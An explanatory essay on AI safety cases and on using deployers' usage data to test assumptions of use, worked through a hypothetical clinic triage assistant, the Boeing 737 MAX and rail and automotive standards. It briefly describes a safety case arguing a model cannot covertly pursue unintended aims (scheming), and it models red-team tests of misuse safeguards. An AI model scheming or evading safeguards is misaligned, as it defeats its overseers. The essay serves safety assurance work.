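# Obtaining real-world usage data from AI deployers to test safety case assumptions

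## Safety cases and the organisations that see how AI is used

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write them, often because a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. In recent years AI developers, academics and the UK government's AI Security Institute have been working out how to write them for advanced AI systems.

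A safety case covers one use in one setting, so it depends on facts about that use that the organisation writing the case often cannot see. An AI company can test a model for months and still not know who types into it at a clinic that bought it through another firm, or whether anybody there reads the answer before acting on it, though the clinic knows this or could find out.

### The parts of a safety case

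In a hypothetical example, a software vendor sells clinics a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's description of symptoms and recommends whether a clinician should see the patient immediately, the same day, or at a routine appointment. The vendor built it on a language model from an AI laboratory, tested it on the records of past adult patients, and wrote a safety case for its use in clinics. Two of the claims in that safety case are about the clinics rather than the software: at most 1% of consultations concern children, and a clinician checks every recommendation before anyone acts on it.

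One common vocabulary divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts one can trust, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the triage assistant, the main claim might be that it delays no more urgent cases than the clinics' reception staff do now. The evidence is the trial on old records. The argument is roughly that the patients in the old records resemble those the clinics will see, and that a clinician will catch some of the remaining mistakes, so urgent cases will wait no more often in practice than they did in the trial.

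The context is the setting for which the claim holds, here clinics that treat mostly adults and have a clinician on duty. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving, and an assumption of use is one about who will use the system, for what, how often or under what supervision. Both of the vendor's statements about the clinics are assumptions of use. The vendor never tested the assistant on children's records, and it can treat that gap in the evidence as tolerable only because of the 1% ceiling.

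*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case a little differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, with context and assumptions together under scope. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The paper sketches a case whose objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Under scope, the sketch records that anyone with a free online account can use the model and that a second AI system flags suspected abuse to staff. It also includes an expiry condition, which requires the developer to write a new case once improvements to the model exceed a margin. That margin is a year's expected gains from better prompting and tooling plus a fixed amount of further training.

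They also want the scope to name uses that the case does not cover, such as medical diagnosis. A triage assistant that a vendor builds on such a model may well fall outside the laboratory's safety case and need its own.

### From nuclear plants to AI laboratories

The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, and for some time afterwards in other industries, assurance mostly meant following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the rules, because a company could follow them all without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. A safety case makes the company responsible for working that out.

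Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that a safety case can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and also hard to review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to confirm a decision already made.

Much of the AI work goes back to two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and one by Clymer and colleagues. The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from release to training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement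 learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". That description fits the wider field. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the AI Security Institute, says that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain more specifically that AI researchers treat the safety case as a justification for release, whereas safety engineers maintain it from the start of development until the system is retired. This seems true of much of the literature, though Buhl and colleagues do say what should happen after release. If a case estimates how often a model refuses harmful requests, they want the developer to track the actual refusal rate in use and to decide beforehand which findings would force a revision.

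Published safety cases can lack detail on these points. Google DeepMind has released a case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not find out which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight. They also could not tell whether "internal" meant the AI laboratory or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, so they did not know how much exposure to harm to allow for. They asked for the argument to specify what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. The developer and the organisation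 using the model belong to the same company here, so the missing facts should have been about as easy to get as they ever will be.

### Who holds the records

Several organisations usually stand between whoever writes a safety case and the people the system affects. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes hosts, application providers, application users and affected people. Its "application users" include both a hospital and a nurse, but it helps to separate them, because the hospital signs the contract and keeps the files while the nurse knows what happens at the desk. With those two separated and the developer added at the top, the chain for the triage assistant looks like this.

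| Role | What it does | In the triage example | What it is likely to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or system and usually writes its safety case | The vendor, for the assistant; the laboratory, for the model inside it | Test results, version history |
| Host | Runs the model on its servers and passes requests to it | A cloud company | Requests and replies as they pass through, volume per customer |
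| Application provider | Builds the product that people open | The vendor again | List of subscribing clinics, session logs |
| Deployer | Puts the system to work in its own activity | The clinics | Patients' files, staff rotas, complaints |
| User | Works with the product directly | Clinicians and reception staff | Little in writing, but they know whether they read the recommendation |
| Affected person | Lives with the result | Patients | Knowledge of what happened afterwards |

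One company can fill several of these roles. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) give the example of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider, even if it rents the servers. OpenAI's staff can count and classify requests without asking another firm, within the limits of the company's privacy promises to users, but they see little of what users then do with the answers.

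When a developer sells a model through a cloud company, the developer may not see how it is used. In 2024 Mistral offered its model Mistral Large through Microsoft's Azure service. A firm that built an application on the model had its own users' data, and Microsoft, as host, received and processed the requests. Mistral could see only what its agreement with Microsoft allowed. Hosts are also limited in how they can use this data, because their customers expect confidentiality, but Stein and colleagues note that hosts might still process it in anonymised form for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

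Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a firm runs one on rented cloud servers, an outside host still handles the requests, but if it uses its own machines, nobody outside the firm has any logs. Collecting usage data at scale becomes very difficult when there are many small hosts of this second kind. This arrangement may be becoming more common. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, describes Chinese developers releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy for firms to adopt and hard to control after release. It warns that systems from abroad could become widely embedded in the UK economy.

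The triage assistant is a cloud arrangement with a vendor between the laboratory and the clinics. The vendor is better placed than the laboratory to see how the assistant is used, because the sessions run through its own product. But a patient's age may appear only in the clinic's files and never in the chat, and the vendor cannot tell from a click on "approve" whether the clinician read anything first. Lee and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model also cannot freeze the configuration it tested, since the model's owner may change the model without notice. The vendor could therefore be unaware that an update at the laboratory has made its test evidence out of date, or that clinics have changed how they use the assistant and its assumptions no longer hold.

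### Three kinds of information after release

Stein and colleagues sort what can be learned about a released system into three kinds. Model integration and usage information covers who uses AI, including which application providers build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily. Hosts usually have these details, while outsiders rely on surveys such as the US Census Bureau's questions to businesses about their use of AI. Application usage information covers how people use a product. It comes from logs, user feedback and field tests, mostly through the application provider. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and slower effects on society such as changes in employment. Outside observation is often a better source for this third kind than the information companies hold.

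For the triage vendor, a children's clinic subscribing would be integration information. The share of sessions that concern a child and the time between a recommendation and a clinician's approval are application usage information. If a child with meningitis got a routine appointment, that would be an incident.

Some of this information is already in a database, and its holder only has to disclose it. Other information has to be produced through an assessment, such as spending a week at a clinic watching how staff handle the recommendations. Stein and Dunlop think most companies have the first kind but not the second. If so, a developer who asks a deployer for the second kind may be told, truthfully, that it doesn't exist.

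They are also wary of usage monitoring by governments. They write that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, and they mention arguments for confining usage monitoring to high-risk industries and to businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents. A clinic's triage tool would still fall within those limits, though its sessions contain some of the most private data there is.

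### Why incident reports come too late

Usage data here means any record of how a deployed system is used, so it covers the first two kinds of information, integration and application usage. It can show that an assumption is false before anyone is harmed, which incident reports generally cannot do. Some invented numbers for the triage assistant show how large this difference can be.

Suppose the clinics run 100,000 consultations a month. The 1% ceiling then allows 1,000 about children, but the true figure is 6,000 because parents find the assistant convenient at weekends. Suppose also that one in 50,000 consultations about a child leads to serious harm because of a wrong recommendation. The expected number of such harms is 6,000 / 50,000 = 0.12 a month, or about one every eight months. If they occur independently, the probability that six months pass without one is e^(−0.72), or about 49%.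 A monthly count of patients' ages would have shown that the assumption was false after the first month.

The first incident is also hard to interpret. Even if the clinics had kept the share of children to 1%, there would still have been about an 11% chance of at least one such harm in the same six months. One injured child is therefore a reason to check the share of children, but by itself is fairly weak evidence that the assumed share is wrong. Without usage data, nobody knows how many consultations were about children, so the incident can't be turned into a rate. This is largely why Stein and colleagues want governments to link the different kinds of information rather than collect incidents alone.

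Failures of the assumption about clinicians can be even harder to notice. Clinicians who check the assistant's output sometimes overrule it, and each time they do so on an urgent case, they leave a record of a near miss. If they start approving its output without checking, these records stop, and the assistant will seem to be improving to anyone who monitors only for problems.

Usage data also has gaps, because people tend to count what they already thought of. The vendor will track children's consultations because the safety case mentions them. But the safety case may not mention patients who describe their symptoms through a relative acting as interpreter, and it could take an incident for anyone to discover the omission.

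## How a safety case depends on assumptions about use

If the triage vendor overlooks patients who speak through a relative, it is probably because nobody asked who would be typing. Sorting assumptions about use into kinds makes omissions like this easier to catch. Most such assumptions fall into five kinds: who uses the system, what tasks they bring to it, how often they use it, how closely people supervise it, and which tools and other systems it connects to.

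### Five kinds of assumption

Three of the five appear in one published example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), written partly at the AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the risk low. It assumes that the users to worry about are novices, individuals with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Well-funded specialists fall outside this definition, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant would not add much to what they can already do.

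The developer also makes assumptions about tasks and volume. It assumes that the harmful requests in its tests resemble the ones real users would make, and that a fixed number of people attempt misuse each year, spread evenly over time. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the same work, the AI Security Institute expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow during deployment.

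Assumptions about users can be hard to tell apart from assumptions about tasks. In the triage example, "patients type in their own symptoms" is an assumption about users, and it is false when a relative acts as interpreter. The 1% ceiling on children is an assumption about tasks, because the user is usually a parent typing for the child.

Assumptions about supervision are common wherever AI does part of a professional's job. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a template that lists meaningful human oversight among the controls on risk. The paper observes that partial automation of work such as diagnosis and driving has so far relied on oversight as a central protection. It adds that oversight can fail even when a person is present, either because they can't see how the AI reached its answer or because their workplace makes it uncomfortable to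 disagree with the AI.

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes wider tool access among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. Suppose a clinic links the triage assistant to its booking system, so that each recommendation immediately books an appointment. The clinician may still check every recommendation, but by then the patient has a confirmation for next Thursday and may have stopped looking for help. The assumption about supervision no longer holds because the tools changed, even though clinicians work as they did before.

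### How the mix of cases changes the failure rate

A system fails more often in some situations than in others, so its overall failure rate depends on how often each situation comes up. To calculate the overall rate, multiply each situation's share of use by the failure rate in that situation and add up the results:

overall failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Here s₁ is the share of use that falls into situation 1, f₁ is the failure rate in that situation, and the shares add up to 1. Engineers call the set of shares the operational profile. A developer can estimate the failure rates by testing, but the shares depend on how its customers use the system.

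The triage assistant fails whenever an urgent case gets a routine appointment. Suppose this happens in 1 in 100,000 consultations about adults and 1 in 1,000 about children.

| Share of consultations about children | Failures with adults, per 100,000 consultations | Failures with children, per 100,000 consultations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 6% | 0.94 | 6.00 | 6.94 |
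| 10% | 0.90 | 10.00 | 10.90 |

At 10%, the assistant fails about 5.5 times as often as at 1%, although the model is the same. For clinics with 100,000 consultations a month, that means about 11 failures a month instead of 2.

Even at the assumed 1% of consultations, children account for half the failures. Each further percentage point adds roughly one failure per 100,000 consultations, about as many as all the adults contribute. If children made up 10% of consultations, halving the adult failure rate would only reduce the total from 10.90 to 10.45 failures per 100,000.

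The vendor doesn't know the failure rate for children because it never tested the assistant on their records. If the rate were 1 in 100, the assistant would fail about 11 times per 100,000 consultations even at clinics that kept to the 1% ceiling. The ceiling therefore limits the risk only if the vendor also has a rough upper limit on the failure rate for children. Usage data can correct the estimated share of consultations that involve children, but the vendor needs tests or records of patient outcomes to correct the failure rate.

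The five kinds of assumption affect different parts of this calculation. Users and tasks determine the shares. Supervision and tools mostly change the failure rates. For example, if clinicians who had been catching nine in ten wrong recommendations stopped reading them, every failure rate would rise tenfold while the shares stayed the same. Multiplying the whole sum by volume gives the number of failures. The calculation also helps the vendor decide what to measure first. The share of children matters because the two failure rates differ by a factor of 100. If the assistant did equally well with left-handed and right-handed patients, even a large error in the share of left-handers would not change the result.

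### What only real use can confirm in the misuse example

The misuse example uses a similar calculation, with an integral in place of the sum. Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm in a year as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of misuse attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people invest in an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. So f(t) corresponds to the shares in the triage calculation and p(t) to the failure rates. Only efforts that last more than two weeks count as attempts. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, and the developer releases it only if this stays below a threshold.

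The safeguards affect p(t), the chance of success after t days. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to test the safeguards by trying to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and records how much time the safeguards add. Someone who would have reached a given chance of success after 20 days now needs 20 days plus the added time. Some people will have given up by then, which is the benefit of the safeguards in the model.

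| Input | Where the example gets it | What real use could add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement | A count of accounts flagged for this kind of misuse |
| Time people invest | Expert judgement | How long flagged accounts stay active |
| Requests per day | Experts, using capability tests | Request logs |
| Match between test requests and real ones | Expert judgement | A comparison with requests that the safeguards blocked |
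| Chance of success for a given time | Expert judgement and capability tests | Very little |
| Time that the safeguards cost | Red team | Signs that the safeguards have weakened since the test |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement | Nothing, one hopes |

Only real use can confirm how many attempts people make, how much time they invest, how quickly they send requests and how closely test requests match real ones. Before release, expert judgement is probably the best anyone can do for these. The claim that red-team members are more capable than the average novice has a similar problem. Clymer and colleagues list evidence about the red team's credentials, pay and resources, but no data on actual novices to compare them with.

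Errors in these inputs have different effects. Twice as many attempts means twice the added risk, but risk does not rise in proportion to persistence. Suppose it takes six weeks to get past the safeguards. If nearly everyone gives up within a month, the safeguards remove nearly all the added risk, but if people keep trying for a year, the delay may not make much difference.

Clymer and colleagues also give the developer a month to respond once the estimated risk approaches the threshold. They justify the month with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. The simulation assumes that the number and timing of attempts stay the same after the failure becomes known. This seems doubtful, since people who had given up might try again, which would leave the developer less than three months.

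They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one pessimistically enough to avoid underestimating the risk. This reduces the need for usage data, because the developer then only has to know that reality is no worse than it assumed. But in the example, the evidence for that is again expert judgement. They also warn that developers who are too pessimistic will be "crying wolf" and burden themselves for little benefit.

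Even good usage data can show only that the developer assumed too few attempts, not that it assumed enough, because a count of flagged accounts leaves out undetected attempts. The example also includes identity checks on account holders, but if the account holder is a deployer that has built its own app on the model, the developer has checked the deployer and doesn't know who uses the app.

### How railways and carmakers pass assumptions on

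A company that makes one component of a larger system may not know what the finished system will be. Railway and automotive engineers handle this by listing the conditions the component's safety depends on and giving the list to whoever uses the component next.

The standard EN 50129 sets the rules for safety cases in European railway signalling. A supplier writes a generic safety case for a product, such as a device that detects trains, and a project team writes a specific one for the line that will use it. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of a version of the standard approved in April 2026, covers generic and specific safety cases, the dependencies between them, and monitoring of systems in operation.

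Safety-related application conditions connect the two. These are the conditions under which the product's safety case holds, such as a maximum temperature inside the equipment cabinet or an interval between inspections. The project team must either show in its own safety case that it meets each condition or pass the condition on to the railway operator, which then writes it into its maintenance schedules and staff rules. According to Railway News' *Europe’s EN 50129*, a typical safety case ends with a statement of any constraints on the system's use.

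A template from the CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, allows safety cases for a generic product, a generic application or a specific project, but only a safety case for a specific project can support an authorisation to put a system into service. Acceptance of a product in one country can make acceptance easier in another, but the standard does not extend this to a specific application.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar idea called a safety element out of context. This is a component that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. A microcontroller maker, for example, might assume that the car will have a separate circuit that restarts the chip if it freezes. It designs the chip on that basis and documents the assumption, which the carmaker checks when it puts the chip into a vehicle. If the car has no such circuit, somebody has to change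 the chip or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

A general-purpose AI model resembles such a component because, by the definition Habli and colleagues use, its developer creates it without explicitly considering the final system. The laboratory whose model the triage assistant uses could give the vendor a list of conditions, and the vendor could give the clinics a list too, with conditions such as "a clinician reads every recommendation before approving it". The clinics would then know the conditions, but the vendor still wouldn't know whether they were meeting them.

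### The assumed pilot in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing stated its assumptions about the pilots who would fly the 737 MAX, and the regulator accepted them, but they were wrong. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor's reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could activate it when it wasn't needed.

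Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise such an activation, counter it at once with the normal controls and without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models. The assumptions were also consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

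Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. But the testers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't experience the fault's other effects, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157. On both flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a sensor fault activated MCAS and also set off these alarms. The three crews reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. On the previous Lion Air flight, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric control, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. That crew landed safely. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS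 pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the electric control, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that the control was back on shortly before impact.

After the preceding Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB does not mention the captain telling the engineer about the automatic nose-down movements. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the captain could hardly have reported it by name. A Lion Air crew had dealt with this exact failure, but the engineer seems not to have been told the part that was relevant to Boeing's assumption.

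Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

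The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing and the makers of other large US aircraft to redo the assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert a pilot might face. It also asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its certification rules. The other two recommendations concerned displays that show pilots which problem to deal with first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for better ways of validating pilots' responses.

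The FAA's own risk estimate assumed that 1 in 100 pilots would fail to react properly. In December 2018, between the two accidents, its staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS the fleet would suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, or one every two years. The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In its defence, the agency told Fox Business that it had issued an emergency directive soon after the first crash (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). But according to the House Transportation Committee, the estimate already took the directive into account.

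The few real cases fitted this assumption badly. By December 2018, a sensor fault had activated MCAS on two known flights, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 reacts wrongly, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights is about 2%. After the Ethiopian accident, two of three such flights had crashed, and the chance of at least two crashes in three is about 3 in 10,000. These figures somewhat overstate the mismatch, because activations that caused no trouble may have gone unnoticed, and two of the flights involved the same aircraft. Still, the record was a good reason to repeat the calculation with a much higher share of crews reacting wrongly. If the number of crashes is proportional to that share, 1 in 10 would have meant 150 crashes.

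The FAA may still lack good data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the US Transportation Department's inspector general had found too little quantifiable data on these reactions in the agency's risk assessment process. The FAA agreed with the inspector general's recommendations.

### Whether general-purpose AI has a definable use

Unlike pilots, the people who use a general-purpose AI model need no licence or manual, and they may ask the same model to draft a letter, fix some code and look at a photo of a rash. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries and known failure modes, which modern AI systems mostly lack. If nobody can list the situations in which people will use a model, nobody can fill in the shares in the formula, and it is hard to see what an assumption of use could refer to.

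A safety case depends much less on who uses a model, or what they ask for, if the developer can show that the model isn't capable of causing the harm in question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as an "inability safety case". The developer still needs an assumption about tools, since a model that cannot do something alone might manage it with a search engine or other software. Once the model is capable enough to cause the harm, the argument no longer holds and the developer has to rely on safeguards.

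More generally, a developer can state the conditions of use and claim safety only within them. This fits the usual definition of a safety case, which Google DeepMind takes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Habli and colleagues go further and argue that a model cannot cause harm by itself. For example, a model can help a non-expert develop a biological weapon only if someone has hostile intent and access to the necessary resources. They want the safety case to cover the whole system in its setting, with the argument about the model as one part.

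This reply works well for the triage assistant because the vendor can say what the assistant is for and which clinics subscribe, even though the laboratory can't say what its model is for. The reply is weaker for a public chatbot, because people will ask about their symptoms even if the developer excludes medical diagnosis from the safety case and forbids it in the terms of service.

Excluded uses still count in the formula as one more situation, with its own share of use and a failure rate that the developer has probably never measured. If 5% of the triage consultations fall outside the stated conditions and the assistant fails in 1 in 1,000 of those, they add 5 failures per 100,000 consultations overall, more than twice as many as occur inside the conditions. Stating conditions therefore narrows what the developer has to prove, but the developer still has to find out how much real use falls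 outside them.

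## Turning an assumption into a measurement

To find out how much real use falls outside its stated conditions, a developer has to turn each condition into something it can count. The triage vendor's 1% ceiling on children includes a number, but it doesn't specify the age at which a patient stops being a child, the period over which to calculate the share, or whether the ceiling applies to each clinic separately or to all of them together. A vendor that wanted to keep its safety case could settle these points after seeing the data, in whatever way brought the share below 1%.

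Data could refute the assumption if it were stated as "in every calendar month, at most 1% of consultations across all subscribing clinics concern a patient under 16". The vendor then needs someone, probably the clinics, to supply the patients' ages. It also has to decide what it will do if the share is higher.

The other assumption, that a clinician checks every recommendation before anyone acts on it, is harder to turn into a measurement. Read literally, it fails if a single recommendation goes unchecked, which will probably happen in the first week, and logs don't record whether a clinician has read anything. The vendor could replace it with a statement about timing, for example that clinicians approve at most 2% of recommendations within three seconds of opening them. The software can measure this, but the measure would miss a clinician who opens a recommendation, answers the phone and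 approves it unread a minute later. A more direct method would be to plant a few wrong recommendations in the queue, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the clinicians catch. The clinics would have to agree to this, and it would take some of their clinicians' time.

| Step | Children | Clinicians' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | At most 1% of each month's consultations concern a patient under 16 | Clinicians catch at least 90% of planted errors each quarter |
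| Quantity | Share of under-16s in a random sample | Share of planted errors caught |
| Source of the data | Clinics' patient files | The vendor's own logs |
| Response to a breach | Ask for the patient's age at the start and send under-16s to reception | Warn the clinics and suspend the assistant where checking has stopped |

### Safety performance indicators

Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles call a measurement of this kind a safety performance indicator, or SPI. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, devotes a chapter to SPIs and requires safety cases to include them. The standard at first described them loosely, as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, proposed a narrower definition, which the standard now uses. Under this definition, an SPI is a metric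 with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Its value has to come from measurement rather than theory. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs revision.

Koopman and Kane class all other metrics as key performance indicators (KPIs). How smoothly a car takes corners is a KPI because it matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. Even a metric that clearly concerns safety may not be an SPI. If a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, nobody can tell whether that is good enough without an account in the safety case of how much the other sensors make up for. The triage vendor's dashboard might show session lengths, patient satisfaction and the share of under-16s. The share of under-16s becomes an SPI only when the vendor links it to the 1% ceiling.

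*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false even when its SPI shows no breach. For example, slow approvals don't prove that anyone read the recommendations. Fast approvals don't prove the opposite either, because the clinician may have read the recommendation on a colleague's screen. So the three-second limit is an SPI for the reworded claim about timing, but only a warning sign for the original claim about checking.

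UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. It does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone, and it strongly recommends comparing the two. If the share of children implies two failures a month and the clinics report seven, something in the vendor's calculation is wrong. The standard also requires developers to record which version of the product each measurement came from and to reconsider their SPIs when they update the software. To do this, the triage vendor would need the laboratory to disclose every change to the underlying model.

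Safety cases are usually too large to have an SPI for every claim. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One triggers when harm occurs even though no SPI lower in the safety case has shown a breach. For the triage assistant, this would happen if a patient who spoke through a relative came to harm while the share of children and the clinicians' checks both looked fine. This meta-SPI is a lagging indicator, so it can't prevent the first such harm, but the vendor would learn from it that its list of assumptions is incomplete.

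### How large a sample the vendor needs

Suppose the clinics let the vendor draw 3,000 consultations at random from a month's 100,000 and look up the patients' ages. If none of the patients is a child, the true share of children could still be slightly above zero. If that share is p, the chance of drawing 3,000 adults is (1 − p)^3000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1% and smaller when p is larger, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the share.

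If no children appear in n consultations, the 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications. They give it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* favours a more general formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

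If 45 of the 3,000 patients are children, the estimate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.0%. The whole interval lies above 1%, so the sample refutes the assumption.

The vendor can work out in advance which results would count for or against the ceiling. A true share of exactly 1% would produce 30 children on average. Counts of 20 or fewer and counts of 40 or more would each occur less than 5% of the time. So 20 or fewer children is good evidence that the share is below 1%, 40 or more is good evidence that it is above 1%, and anything in between is inconclusive.

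A smaller sample will often be inconclusive even when the assumption is true. Finding no children among 300 patients would put the upper bound at 1%. But if the true share is 0.5%, well within the ceiling, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one child, and a single child would push the bound above 1%.

### Harms that are rare or go unreported

Measuring harms this way takes far more data. Suppose the vendor wants to show that the assistant gives an urgent case a routine appointment in at most 2 in 100,000 consultations, which is about the rate that the failure-rate formula gives when 1% of consultations concern children. By the rule of three, the vendor would need 150,000 consultations without such a failure, or a month and a half of use. But a run with no failures is likely only if the assistant is considerably better than the vendor claims. At a true rate of 2 in 100,000,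 the vendor should expect three failures in that time, and even at half that rate it would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one.

A few failures are also weak evidence that an assumption is false. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. A single incident doesn't refute that claim, because it may be the one the safety case allowed for, so somebody has to check the whole fleet's record. Similarly, if the triage assistant fails at a rate of 2 per 100,000 consultations, about one month in twenty will have five or more failures by chance.

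These calculations assume that the vendor hears about every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a treatment caused no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Here, thoroughness is the capture rate, the share of failures that someone reports. If the capture rate is c, the upper bound is 3/(c × n) instead of 3/n. Hospital staff leave many incidents unreported, so suppose clinics report one failure in ten. The vendor then needs 1.5 million consultations without a reported failure, which takes 15 months.

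The vendor also has to estimate the capture rate, which it can't do from the reports alone. It could ask hospitals which patients they admitted as emergencies after the assistant had given them a routine appointment, then check how many of these cases the clinics had reported. Suppose the clinics reported 4 out of 20. The estimated capture rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so the vendor might need anything from 340,000 to 2.6 million consultations. To be cautious, it could combine the lowest plausible capture rate with the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 95%. An overly pessimistic result is still better than ignoring the capture rate, but it could lead the vendor to withdraw an assistant that is safe enough.

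Some urgent cases will also be delayed whether or not clinics use the assistant. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a similar problem in a study of the painkiller methoxyflurane. The researchers expected to recruit 1,250 patients within two years. If none of them had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in this population regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken it. The triage vendor could likewise compare its clinics with others that still rely on reception staff, which is the comparison its main claim already makes.

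### Clinics that send no data

The discussion so far assumes that the vendor can sample from every clinic, but in practice some will send nothing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One gap it lists is that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor this and pass it on. One participant stressed the need to know who is using a system, such as children or doctors, because this "changes the stakes".

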